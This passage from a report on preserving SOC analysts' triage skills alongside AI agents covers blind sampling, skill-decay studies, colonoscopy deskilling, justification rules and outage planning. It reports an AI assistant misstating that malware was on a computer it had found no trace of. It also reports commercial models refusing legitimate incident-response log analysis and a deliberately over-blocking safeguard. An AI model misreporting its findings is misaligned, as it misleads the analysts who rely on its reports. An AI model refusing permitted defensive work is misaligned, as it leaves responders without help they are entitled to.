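For that, the team has to plant simulated attacks. One per shift would give each analyst about six a month. Attacks would then make up 7% of the closed alerts in the sample, about 70 times the assumed real rate, which might lead analysts to flag alerts more readily than usual. One a day would be closer to real work but would give each analyst only two a month. The team could start with one per shift and cut back once scores are steady.

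The sample also catches few of the attacks the AI misses. On the same assumption, the AI wrongly closes about 24 attacks a month, and only about one of them appears in the sample. Even if analysts find no attacks in 1,000 sampled alerts and would have recognised every one, the true rate of attacks could still be as high as three in 1,000 (the upper 95% limit). Scoring the AI on seeded cases is a much quicker way to learn how much it misses.

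A purely random draw will also consist mostly of common types of alert. An analyst might see 50 failed logins before one case of stolen files. For practice, the team should draw more heavily from rare types, and keep a small random portion if it wants an unbiased estimate of the AI's errors.

If the agent gathers the records and hides only its verdict, triage gets faster. At five minutes an alert, 10 hours would cover 120 alerts instead of 40. Analysts would practise judgement three times as often but wouldn't practise finding the records, so some turns should still be fully manual.

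### How fast skill fades without use

How often analysts need a turn at manual work depends on how quickly they lose the skill. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. The average loss grew with the length of the gap, from almost nothing when people were retested almost immediately to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss that large would put a typical trainee below about 92% of the group as it had performed at the end of training. Triage is a mental task in which accuracy matters most, and the studies found more loss on mental tasks and tasks judged on accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks judged on speed.

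A much larger review of 457 reports, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimated that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without use, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. But the review covered only skills with a physical component. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel's 2023 dissertation on the same question, does not count reciting the steps of a procedure or picking the right answer from a list as showing the skill. Most of an analyst's work falls outside that definition. If mental skills do fade faster than physical ones, 6.5 months may be too long an estimate for a newly trained analyst.

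Results vary widely around these averages. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, although the large review's estimates imply that most of the gain in accuracy would be gone after a year. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that defibrillation and emergency airway skills fade four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, while dialysis catheter insertion skills last at least a year.

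The people in these studies had mostly just learned the skill. An analyst who has triaged alerts for five years probably loses the skill more slowly, but the research gives little indication of how much more slowly. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020) reviewed 40 studies, 39 of them medical, and found that most recorded a decline. Novices' skills declined faster without practice. The review called for more research on the best interval between refreshers, especially for complex skills outside medicine.

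### The colonoscopy study

The closest evidence on experienced people who work alongside AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen.

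The centres were taking part in a trial, so their equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date, and the doctors kept doing part of their work without it. In roughly the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the AI off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

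The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests the heavier workload could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

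The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and people over 60 are much more likely to have adenomas. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually good period is often followed by an ordinary one without any loss of skill.

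With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was also below their rate before they had the tool, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whom the AI has already made worse. But harder or more hurried examinations could also have lowered the rate both with and without the AI.

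Even if AI did cause the fall, it seems unlikely that the doctors forgot their skills. Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill, and they still did 47% of their examinations without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who are used to AI support may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

If that is right, alternating between aided and unaided work may not protect analysts' skills, because they may come to treat the unaided days as a lesser version of the job. Each doctor did about 34 examinations with the AI off in those three months, and detection still fell. Scoring people on unaided work might help, though nobody tested that here.

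Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
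|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the 0.69 found in the Polish study, so the Norwegian data make a loss that large unlikely, at least on this measure. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and juniors improve over time whatever tools they use.

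Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any harm might fade once the tool has gone. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues that counts somewhat against this explanation. It found no decline in unaided detection over three years after AI came in, though doctors may have improved with experience over such a long period.

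The Polish study is more relevant to a SOC, because an outage begins while analysts are still using the AI every day. A lapse in attention would do most harm in their first few hours without it. If a supplier withdrew its product, the situation would be closer to the Norwegian study, because analysts would have months to readjust. A team can check for a lapse by comparing analysts' scores on seeded cases early and late in a manual shift.

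Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in one of the letters it drew from other doctors, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a published reply, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one clinical study, the Polish one.

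The literature that Gan and Gan survey documents a decline only in medicine and aviation, and includes no comparable measurement of security analysts. A SOC could produce better evidence than the Polish centres did by hiding the AI's verdict on randomly chosen alerts instead of for whole days. A team that hasn't yet adopted an AI tool should test its analysts first, because it can't get that baseline later.

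### A recency rule modelled on nuclear power

US rules for nuclear reactor operators, as Gan and Gan describe them, combine several safeguards that would be useful in a SOC. To keep active status, a licensed operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours of supervised work before resuming the role. Every licence holder also takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

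A 5% blind sample would also give each analyst on the invented team 60 hours of unaided triage a quarter, but that is a coincidence and doesn't make 60 the right number for a SOC. The rule also counts time spent doing the operator's job with whatever automation it involves. If a SOC copied that wording, analysts could qualify by approving the AI's verdicts for seven shifts, so the SOC's version has to require unaided work.

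Gan and Gan suggest borrowing the minimum amount of practice, the regular test and the supervised return, and setting the minimum by the detection target instead of by hours. For the invented team, a first version could read as follows:

- Each analyst triages at least 90 live alerts unaided every quarter, including at least five from each of the ten alert families. A 2% blind sample would supply 96, if the team weights it towards the rarer families.
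- Each analyst takes the unaided test every quarter.
- An analyst who misses the minimum, perhaps after parental leave, does 40 hours of unaided triage while a qualified colleague checks the decisions. Until then, the rota doesn't count her towards the people who could run a shift without the AI.

Ninety alerts take an analyst 22.5 hours, or about 5% of the team's time if everyone does them. The minimum of 90 is a guess. The quarterly cycle is easier to defend, because the fastest-fading of the medical skills above lasted at least four months. If scores fall over several quarters among analysts who meet the minimum, the team should raise it. Analysts shouldn't choose their own alerts, because they will pick the quickest ones.

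Without such a rule, rotation is likely to disappear. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's economic model of fallback skill, a firm gives up some output today to keep its workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill they need when the AI fails. Rotation lengthens this week's queue, while its benefit may not show for years. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation whose tool improves cuts practice on routine work before it cuts training, because the first units of training are cheaper.

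Firms that monitor other companies' networks may have a commercial reason to keep their analysts practising manual work. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 model by Bauer in which preserved skill, combined with legal liability, can signal a firm's competence to customers. A monitoring firm could publish its analysts' scores on tests taken without AI, though customers would need some assurance that the tests were hard.

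### Whether juniors should still triage by hand

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, which sells AI for email security, says her team no longer needed five permanent staff for first-level triage after deploying the company's models. The existing staff moved up to the hardest investigations. Titus turned the remaining first-level work into a programme for university students, who learn the basics of email security alongside the AI. She expects some of them to become full-time hires.

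Her reason is that if the AI stops working, "you need people to be able to go back to the grassroots". She also argues that someone who understands the work has to check periodically that the tool is catching what it should.

The scheme is a sensible way to train recruits, but it may not prepare a SOC for an outage. The interns learn alongside the AI, so they may never triage a full queue without it. They are also unlikely to be on shift overnight. The permanent staff, who would have to take over in an overnight outage, have been promoted and no longer do first-level work. Titus gives no figures on how many interns she has hired or how well they work unaided. A SOC that copied the scheme should have the interns do part of their triage with the AI's verdict hidden, and include the permanent staff in the rotation.

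Other vendors in the same article see less value in manual triage. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs, says juniors can supervise the AI's investigations from their first day. He reports that they are more satisfied and move into specialist jobs sooner. Titus herself thinks new analysts learn faster by taking apart the AI's work. They each have products to sell, and Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less when they had AI help. That is a reason to doubt that watching an AI teaches as much as doing the work. The vendors are probably right that a lot of first-level triage is tedious, since the university analysts spent much of their shifts copying and waiting.

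Boredom and burnout are good reasons to keep manual turns short. For an analyst who works 4.2 shifts a week, one manual shift a month is about one shift in 18, which most people could tolerate. Supervising an AI can be dull too, and the pilots Casner studied let their minds wander most when the automation was flying.

A stronger objection is that manual work is slower. An agent as fast as CORTEX would finish the clerk's case about 12 minutes before a junior working by hand, and a real intruder would have that extra time. Juniors will also miss attacks that the AI would have caught. Keeping the AI running in the background, as on a manual shift, limits both harms.

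That safeguard depends on a working AI, so the team loses it in a real outage. It also removes some of the pressure of unaided work, because the junior knows something else is checking. The organiser can at least hide the AI's verdicts until the end of the shift, so that the junior doesn't wait to be corrected.

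## Requiring analysts to justify AI conclusions

Even with rotation, analysts make most of their decisions with the AI's verdict in front of them. A team can require them to justify that verdict before acting on it. This might catch the AI's errors, and it might also help analysts stay able to reason without the AI. Researchers have often tested whether it catches errors, with mixed results. There is much less evidence that it preserves skill, and a rule that does one won't necessarily do the other.

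### Five forms of the rule

| Form | What the analyst does | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Reads the records and writes a provisional verdict before the AI's verdict and summary appear | She types "unsure" every time to reveal the AI's answer |
| Raw evidence | Links each reason to the original log line | She links the lines the AI chose, without opening them |
| Overturning evidence | Names a finding that would reverse the verdict, and records whether she looked for it | She names something she already knows isn't there |
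| Second approval | Gets another analyst to agree before the alert closes | The colleague approves in seconds, out of trust |
| Sampled review | Defends a few randomly chosen closed cases to a senior colleague | She prepares by rereading the AI's reasoning |

The best form of justification depends on why analysts defer to the tool. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of relying on automated aids, distinguishes weak bias, where people follow the tool without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong bias, where they know about that evidence and follow the tool anyway.

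In the finance clerk's case, an analyst who closes the alert without opening the mail records shows the weak bias. If she finds a new forwarding rule there and still closes the alert because the AI called it harmless, she shows the strong bias. Requiring raw log lines should help mainly with the weak bias, because she has to open the records to get them. Requiring her to write down in advance what evidence would change her mind should help more with the strong bias, because she will find it harder to dismiss a forwarding rule if she has already listed it.

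### One alert, justified badly and well

Suppose the AI's summary of the clerk's Lisbon login reads: "Login from company remote-access gateway. Multi-factor authentication passed. No unusual activity after sign-in. Verdict: harmless." Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone.

The summary is plausible but wrong. An intruder has lured the clerk to a fake sign-in page and stolen the session token, a piece of data that keeps a user signed in. The intruder works from a server rented from the same hosting company that runs the real gateway.

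| The AI's claim | Weak justification | Strong justification |
|---|---|---|
| The login came from the company gateway | "Company gateway, confirmed by lookup" | The login address ends in 82 and the gateway's only address ends in 20. They share a hosting company, which rents servers to anyone |
| Multi-factor authentication passed | "MFA passed" | The sign-in record shows that an earlier sign-in satisfied the check, so nobody entered a code at 09:40. The account has never used this device |
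| No unusual activity followed | "No follow-on activity" | The agent searched only login records. The mail server recorded a new forwarding rule at 09:47 |

The weak justification takes a minute to write and would satisfy an auditor who checks that the analyst gave reasons. But every reason came from the AI, and the analyst would have written the same words if the summary had been true, so nobody reading the ticket could tell whether she had checked anything.

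The analyst who wrote the strong justification first saw only the alert and the login record, and she noted "suspicious, unknown device" before opening the AI's summary. She then wrote that either of two findings would overturn a verdict that the alert was harmless: an address missing from the gateway list, or any change to the account after 09:40. She went to the mail server to check for account changes. The work might take eight minutes, and a colleague could check it in two by opening the records she linked.

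Banstola and colleagues recorded a real error of this kind, though the AI was wrong in the other direction. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so a detection rule triggered an alert, which linked to a known malware sample as background. The Companion reported the sample as though it were on the computer, even though it had written in its draft that it found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless. An analyst required to cite a log line from the computer as evidence of the malware would find none.

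### Telling people to check, and adding a second person

Psychologists studied automation bias decades before language models, often in simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

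In the first experiment, with 80 students, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students with the aid still handled more events correctly overall than those without it (about 89 against 84), which is a reason to keep such aids.

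The second experiment tested several remedies that managers still use. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Some groups saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Skitka also varied the training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
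| Taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, and told to check | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about errors made a significant difference. The instruction to check, the "Verify" prompt and the second person did not. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no alert.

A policy that analysts must verify AI output is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself, and a "verified" checkbox closely resembles the prompt that failed. Teaching analysts how people go wrong with automated aids is cheap and probably worth doing. But even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and Skitka tested them minutes after their lesson, whereas security analysts might forget theirs within weeks.

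Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and were more pessimistic. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since her lesson cut one kind of error by a third and left the other unchanged. The finding about experts matters most for a SOC, because many teams treat seniority as the safeguard.

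The second person's failure raises doubts about second approval, which security teams already use elsewhere. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, by Thurner, Jost and colleagues, said their SOC releases a response procedure only after at least two people have approved it. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time. If two analysts had to approve each decision and erred independently, both would miss it about 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46).

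Two analysts won't err independently if the second sees the AI's verdict and the first analyst's agreement. Each may also be less careful because they rely on the other. The copilots in Skitka's study had arithmetic problems to work on while they monitored the screen, much as a second approver has her own queue. A second review comes close to its full benefit only if the second analyst sees the records but neither verdict. That takes as much work as triaging the alert again, so a team can do it only for the alerts where a mistake would do most harm.

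### Holding people accountable

In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had made them less responsible tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). This suggests that holding people accountable for their decisions could reduce such errors. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in the laboratory. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

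The effect disappeared with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities to make the same errors. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. When the researchers looked back over the data, though, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors.

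Professionals may already feel as accountable as they are going to, so an outside demand would add little. Or careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case feeling accountable isn't what makes them check. Either way, analysts resemble the pilots more than the students, so a manager's announcement that they will answer for their tickets will probably have little effect.

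When the pilots described how they had reached a decision, they also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared. An analyst who writes her reasons an hour after closing an alert could make the same mistake in good faith. She should save links to the log lines as she works, and a reviewer who asks about a case should open those records with her rather than rely on her account.

The team's performance measures probably matter too. In the laboratory, holding people accountable for accuracy helped. A SOC that counts closed tickets holds its analysts accountable for speed, even if it also requires them to justify AI conclusions.

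### Making people think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, provides the best support for having analysts record a verdict before seeing the AI's. The study compared three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice, with two ordinary designs that showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation. One forcing design asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. The 199 participants did a task about the ingredients of meals.

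People who used the forcing designs accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who got explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A manager who chooses a workflow by asking analysts which they prefer may therefore pick the least protective one.

People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. In a SOC, they are probably the analysts who would have checked anyway. A rule that works on average may therefore do little for the analyst the manager wrote it for, and only individual test scores would show this.

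The experiment was about meals, and its participants, unlike analysts on an overnight shift with a long queue, had no backlog and no reason to fear missing an intruder. Still, a SOC can apply the central idea by having its ticketing system hide the AI's summary and verdict until the analyst enters a verdict. Hiding only the AI's verdict is not enough, because a summary such as "login from company remote-access gateway" reveals the answer.

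### Whether explanations help

Letting analysts read and judge an AI's written reasoning may not protect them from blind trust, although vendors often present it as the safeguard. In Bono's trial, analysts could read the agent's reasons and still often followed its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues' comparison is also evidence against the vendors' claim.

Evidence from a SOC supports this. Analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool that their SOC had deployed, and it did not make them more accurate, according to work by Nyre-Yu and colleagues cited in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026).

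They also describe controlled experiments by Kramer and colleagues, in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real security incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the summaries could be more readable and consistent and take less effort to write. A justification based on a summary will lack whatever the summary left out, and an analyst can't notice a missing detail by reading the summary more carefully.

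Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and described research on modern AI workplaces as still limited.

Evidence from outside the model is more useful than the model's reasoning. The university analysts at first refused to accept the Companion's written account of what each lookup had returned, even when it was right, and one repeated every query by hand. Banstola and colleagues then had the software capture a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The language model handled only text, so it couldn't have invented the image. Analysts closed three tickets with the Companion in the more than four weeks before the change and 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105.

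That measures how willing analysts were to use the evidence and doesn't show that they were better at judging it. A genuine screenshot can also support a false claim. In the malware case, a page about the sample would have been real but proved nothing about the computer. The team should ask for the record that connects the evidence to the account or machine in question, because a screenshot of a reputation service rarely does.

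### What security staff expect

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who had all used language models: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. The researchers asked each person how serious and how likely five risks were. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, ahead of fabricated output, bias, declining performance over time and data leaks.

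Most interviewees blamed people more than the technology for over-reliance, and a few admitted they didn't always check the model's output. Thurner and colleagues sorted the causes into seven human factors. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how much a justification rule would help with each.

| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance | Would justification help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more | A little. A junior can cite a log line without understanding it |
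| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Possibly, if she decides before seeing the AI's verdict |
| Normalisation | Trust grows and people drift into uncritical acceptance | Yes, while someone reviews the justifications |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut | No. The rule adds work |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less capacity to evaluate | No, for the same reason |
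| Presentation bias | The model gives coherent explanations even when it is wrong | Yes, if reasons must come from raw records |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable for a shared decision | Perhaps, though accountability had no clear effect on pilots |

Two of the seven get worse if justifying AI conclusions takes analysts much time, which is a strong argument for keeping the justifications short and requiring them selectively.

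The interviewees disagreed about how useful a model's explanations are. Many wanted the model to give reasons and sources so that they could verify its output. One engineer had seen models reason soundly towards a wrong answer, which suggests that explanations may make people more likely to trust wrong answers. An analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that these tools help juniors most. If they are right, an expert needs to check a junior analyst's justification.

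These are opinions, and the design may have influenced them. Over-reliance ranked first among five risks that the researchers had chosen. The interviewees were volunteers with experience of language models, mostly in Western Europe, and may have overstated how carefully they check. Thurner and colleagues propose a far more informative experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model, while the researchers vary the reasoning, sources and confidence it displays.

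### How the rule decays

A security manager told Thurner and colleagues that once people find that the model works, "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Then they skip it again. Analysts can keep submitting written justifications after they stop reviewing, because the AI can write those too.

**Analysts paste the AI's reasoning.** On 35 of the university's 108 tickets, the analyst filed the Companion's text word for word. On 26, the analyst deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty, which made the ticket look more certain than the AI's original text. This doesn't prove the analysts were careless, since they added their own screenshots on 51 tickets and sometimes knew something that settled the doubt, as with the students' tunnels. But a manager reading the finished tickets couldn't tell whether an edit had been made carefully.

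Analysts could also write their own instructions for the Companion, including the layout of its reports. Tickets written under these personal instructions kept a median of 98.2% of the Companion's draft, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Pasted reasoning is even harder to spot when the AI writes in the analyst's preferred format. A minimum length for justifications would make matters worse, because a language model can easily produce long text. It is better to ask for short, checkable items, such as a link, a time and a provisional verdict that the system timestamps before it reveals the AI's.

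If reviewers check whether forms are complete, analysts will learn which phrases pass. Reviewers should instead pick cases at random, including ones where nobody suspects a mistake. They should begin with the AI's text hidden, open the raw records and ask the analyst to show how those records lead to her verdict. If reviewers chose only tickets that went wrong, analysts would learn to treat a review as an accusation and write defensively.

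**Analysts override good advice to look independent.** This is likely if a manager tracks how often each person disagrees with the AI and treats a low figure as a sign of laziness. Suppose the AI's suggestion is right on 95 of the 100 alerts that the invented team's analysts see each day. If analysts reverse ten suggestions at random to seem thoughtful, they will on average correct 0.5 errors and create 9.5 new ones. The overall disagreement rate is a poor measure of whether analysts are checking the AI's work. A better measure is how often they disagree when the AI is wrong, but the team can calculate this only on cases with known answers, such as practice cases with planted AI errors.

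Managers can also undermine the rule by keeping it in force when nobody has time to follow it. When the queue doubles, analysts will skip some work, and if they aren't allowed to skip the justifications, they will fake them. A shift lead should be able to suspend the rule for routine alerts and record when they did. The team then knows which decisions nobody checked and can review some of them later.

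### A version the invented team could afford

The team could ask analysts for a provisional verdict and one linked record on each of the 100 alerts that reach them, and ask for the rest of the justification only in serious cases. The times below are assumptions.

| Requirement | Alerts | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional verdict and one linked record | All 100, at 3 minutes each | 5 hours |
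| Overturning evidence, named and searched for | 10 closures on accounts that control money or systems, at 5 minutes each | 50 minutes |
| Blind second approval | The same 10, at 5 minutes each | 50 minutes |
| Sampled review | Two cases per analyst per month, 15 minutes for two people | 30 minutes |

The total is a little over seven hours, or about 10% of the team's 72 analyst-hours. The first row accounts for most of it, so a team under pressure could ask for the linked record only when an analyst closes an alert, because nobody will look at a closed alert again, while an escalated one gets a second look anyway. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed shared this priority, as they thought a model should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people.

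The rule doesn't cover the 800 alerts that the AI closes by itself. Analysts would see some of those only if they were given a blind sample of closed alerts.

### Catching errors now and keeping skill

The experiments on training, accountability and forced thinking all measured decisions that people made while using the aid. They show which rules might help people catch errors at the time, but not how well those people would have worked without the aid a month later.

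The closest evidence on skill comes from Shen and Tamkin's study, in which the two programmers who questioned the AI about its code until they understood it did best on the later test. This fits the idea that explaining an answer to yourself builds skill, but doesn't establish it, because only two people did this and they chose their own approach.

Some forms of justification also give analysts more practice at unaided triage than others. An analyst who decides before she sees the AI's verdict has to interpret the records, which is most of what she would do in an outage. An analyst who approves a colleague's verdict practises much less. No form gives practice in searching if the agent has already collected the records, so justified tickets shouldn't count towards the quarterly minimum of unaided alerts.

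The invented team could test the question itself. For six months, seven randomly chosen analysts would record a verdict before seeing the AI's, while the other eight would read the AI's summary and approve or reject it. Everyone would take the unaided 25-case test before and after. With that many cases, the final comparison could detect only a difference in d′ of about 0.6 or more, roughly the gap between the team's score of 1.54 and its target of 2.12. A smaller benefit could still be worthwhile, but the team would need results from several SOCs to detect it.

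## Preparing and drilling for an AI outage

A rule about justifying the AI's verdicts doesn't help during an outage, because the AI gives no verdicts. Three people on the invented team then have to read the 300 alerts that arrive each shift. How well they cope depends on how long the outage lasts and what else stops working, and both vary a great deal.

### How AI services have failed

Some failures end before anyone can react. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) describes a 13-minute incident in June 2025 in which a faulty routing rule made most requests to one of its main services fail. An API is the connection through which other companies' software, including security tools, uses a model.

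Two weeks earlier, a routine update had cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI put the peak failure rate for API requests at about 25%. For an agent, that can amount to a near-total outage. If an agent makes ten requests per alert and stops at the first failure, it finishes about 6% of its investigations (0.75 multiplied by itself ten times). If it tries each request up to three times, it finishes about 85%. Real failures tend to cluster, so retries would help less in practice.

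An outage may also affect only some products or models. On 16 July 2026, errors on Anthropic's Claude models lasted from 18:30 to 22:15 UTC, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Most errors came in the first hour, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still failing after most other models had recovered.

IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), from a tracking site that quotes the providers' own notices, records 78 minutes of errors that affected the API. The same site's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records 4 hours 24 minutes of trouble with chat conversations and two related products, but does not list the API among the affected products. During the ChatGPT outage, a security product that used the API might have kept working, while analysts who paste logs into ChatGPT would have lost access to that help. A manager can't tell how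 much of the team an outage has affected without knowing which analysts work this way.

A second AI provider is a less reliable backup than it seems because it can fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, Claude had errors from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC (Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026)), and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had them from 14:58 to 16:55 (Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026)), an overlap of about 78 minutes. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026), apparently about the same morning, reports that Grok was also failing and that trouble at Microsoft's Azure cloud had led to speculation about a shared cause.

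### When the security platform fails

An AI tool may be working while the platform it depends on is down. On 29 May 2025, customers of SentinelOne, which sells software that protects companies' computers, lost access to its management console for about six and a half hours. SentinelOne (2025) traced this to a software flaw that deleted the network routes connecting its systems. The protection on each computer kept running, but security teams couldn't see what it was blocking. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) described them as "flying blind". The failure also interrupted access for other software, so an AI agent that relied on SentinelOne's data would have lost it too.

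SentinelOne's managed response service, which watches customers' systems, also lost visibility. It happened again in October 2025, when an outage at Amazon's cloud service AWS disrupted SentinelOne for 27 hours (Pingoru, *SentinelOne incident*, 2025). A SOC that plans to call in an outside firm should therefore ask which platform the firm uses.

A security tool can also take down the computers it protects. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update knocked about 8.5 million Windows devices offline, according to Axios. If analysts' laptops run the same software as everyone else's, the SOC loses them just when it needs them. A few machines with a different operating system and a printed copy of the plan are an inexpensive backup.

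### Withdrawn models and refusals

A government order can also make a model unavailable, and engineers can't fix that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

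Few SOCs had probably come to depend on a model that was three days old. The controls covered only those two models, so a team that had kept its settings for an older one could have gone back to it. Without any AI, though, the hypothetical team would have left 612 alerts unread each day, or about 11,000 over the 18 days. Even highly skilled analysts could not review that many extra alerts by hand, so for a long suspension the team needs a replacement model that it has already tested on its own alerts.

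Refusals are harder to plan for because the service appears to be working. In July 2026, the AI model host Hugging Face was attacked. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes the incident as one of the first real-world examples of an autonomous AI attack. The company's security team tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

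Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to block some probably harmless requests so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. When it restored the model, it added a filter that more often flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A SOC should record which model answered, because its tests of Fable 5 are weak evidence of how Opus 4.8 will perform. It should also repeat its tests after each change to the safeguards.

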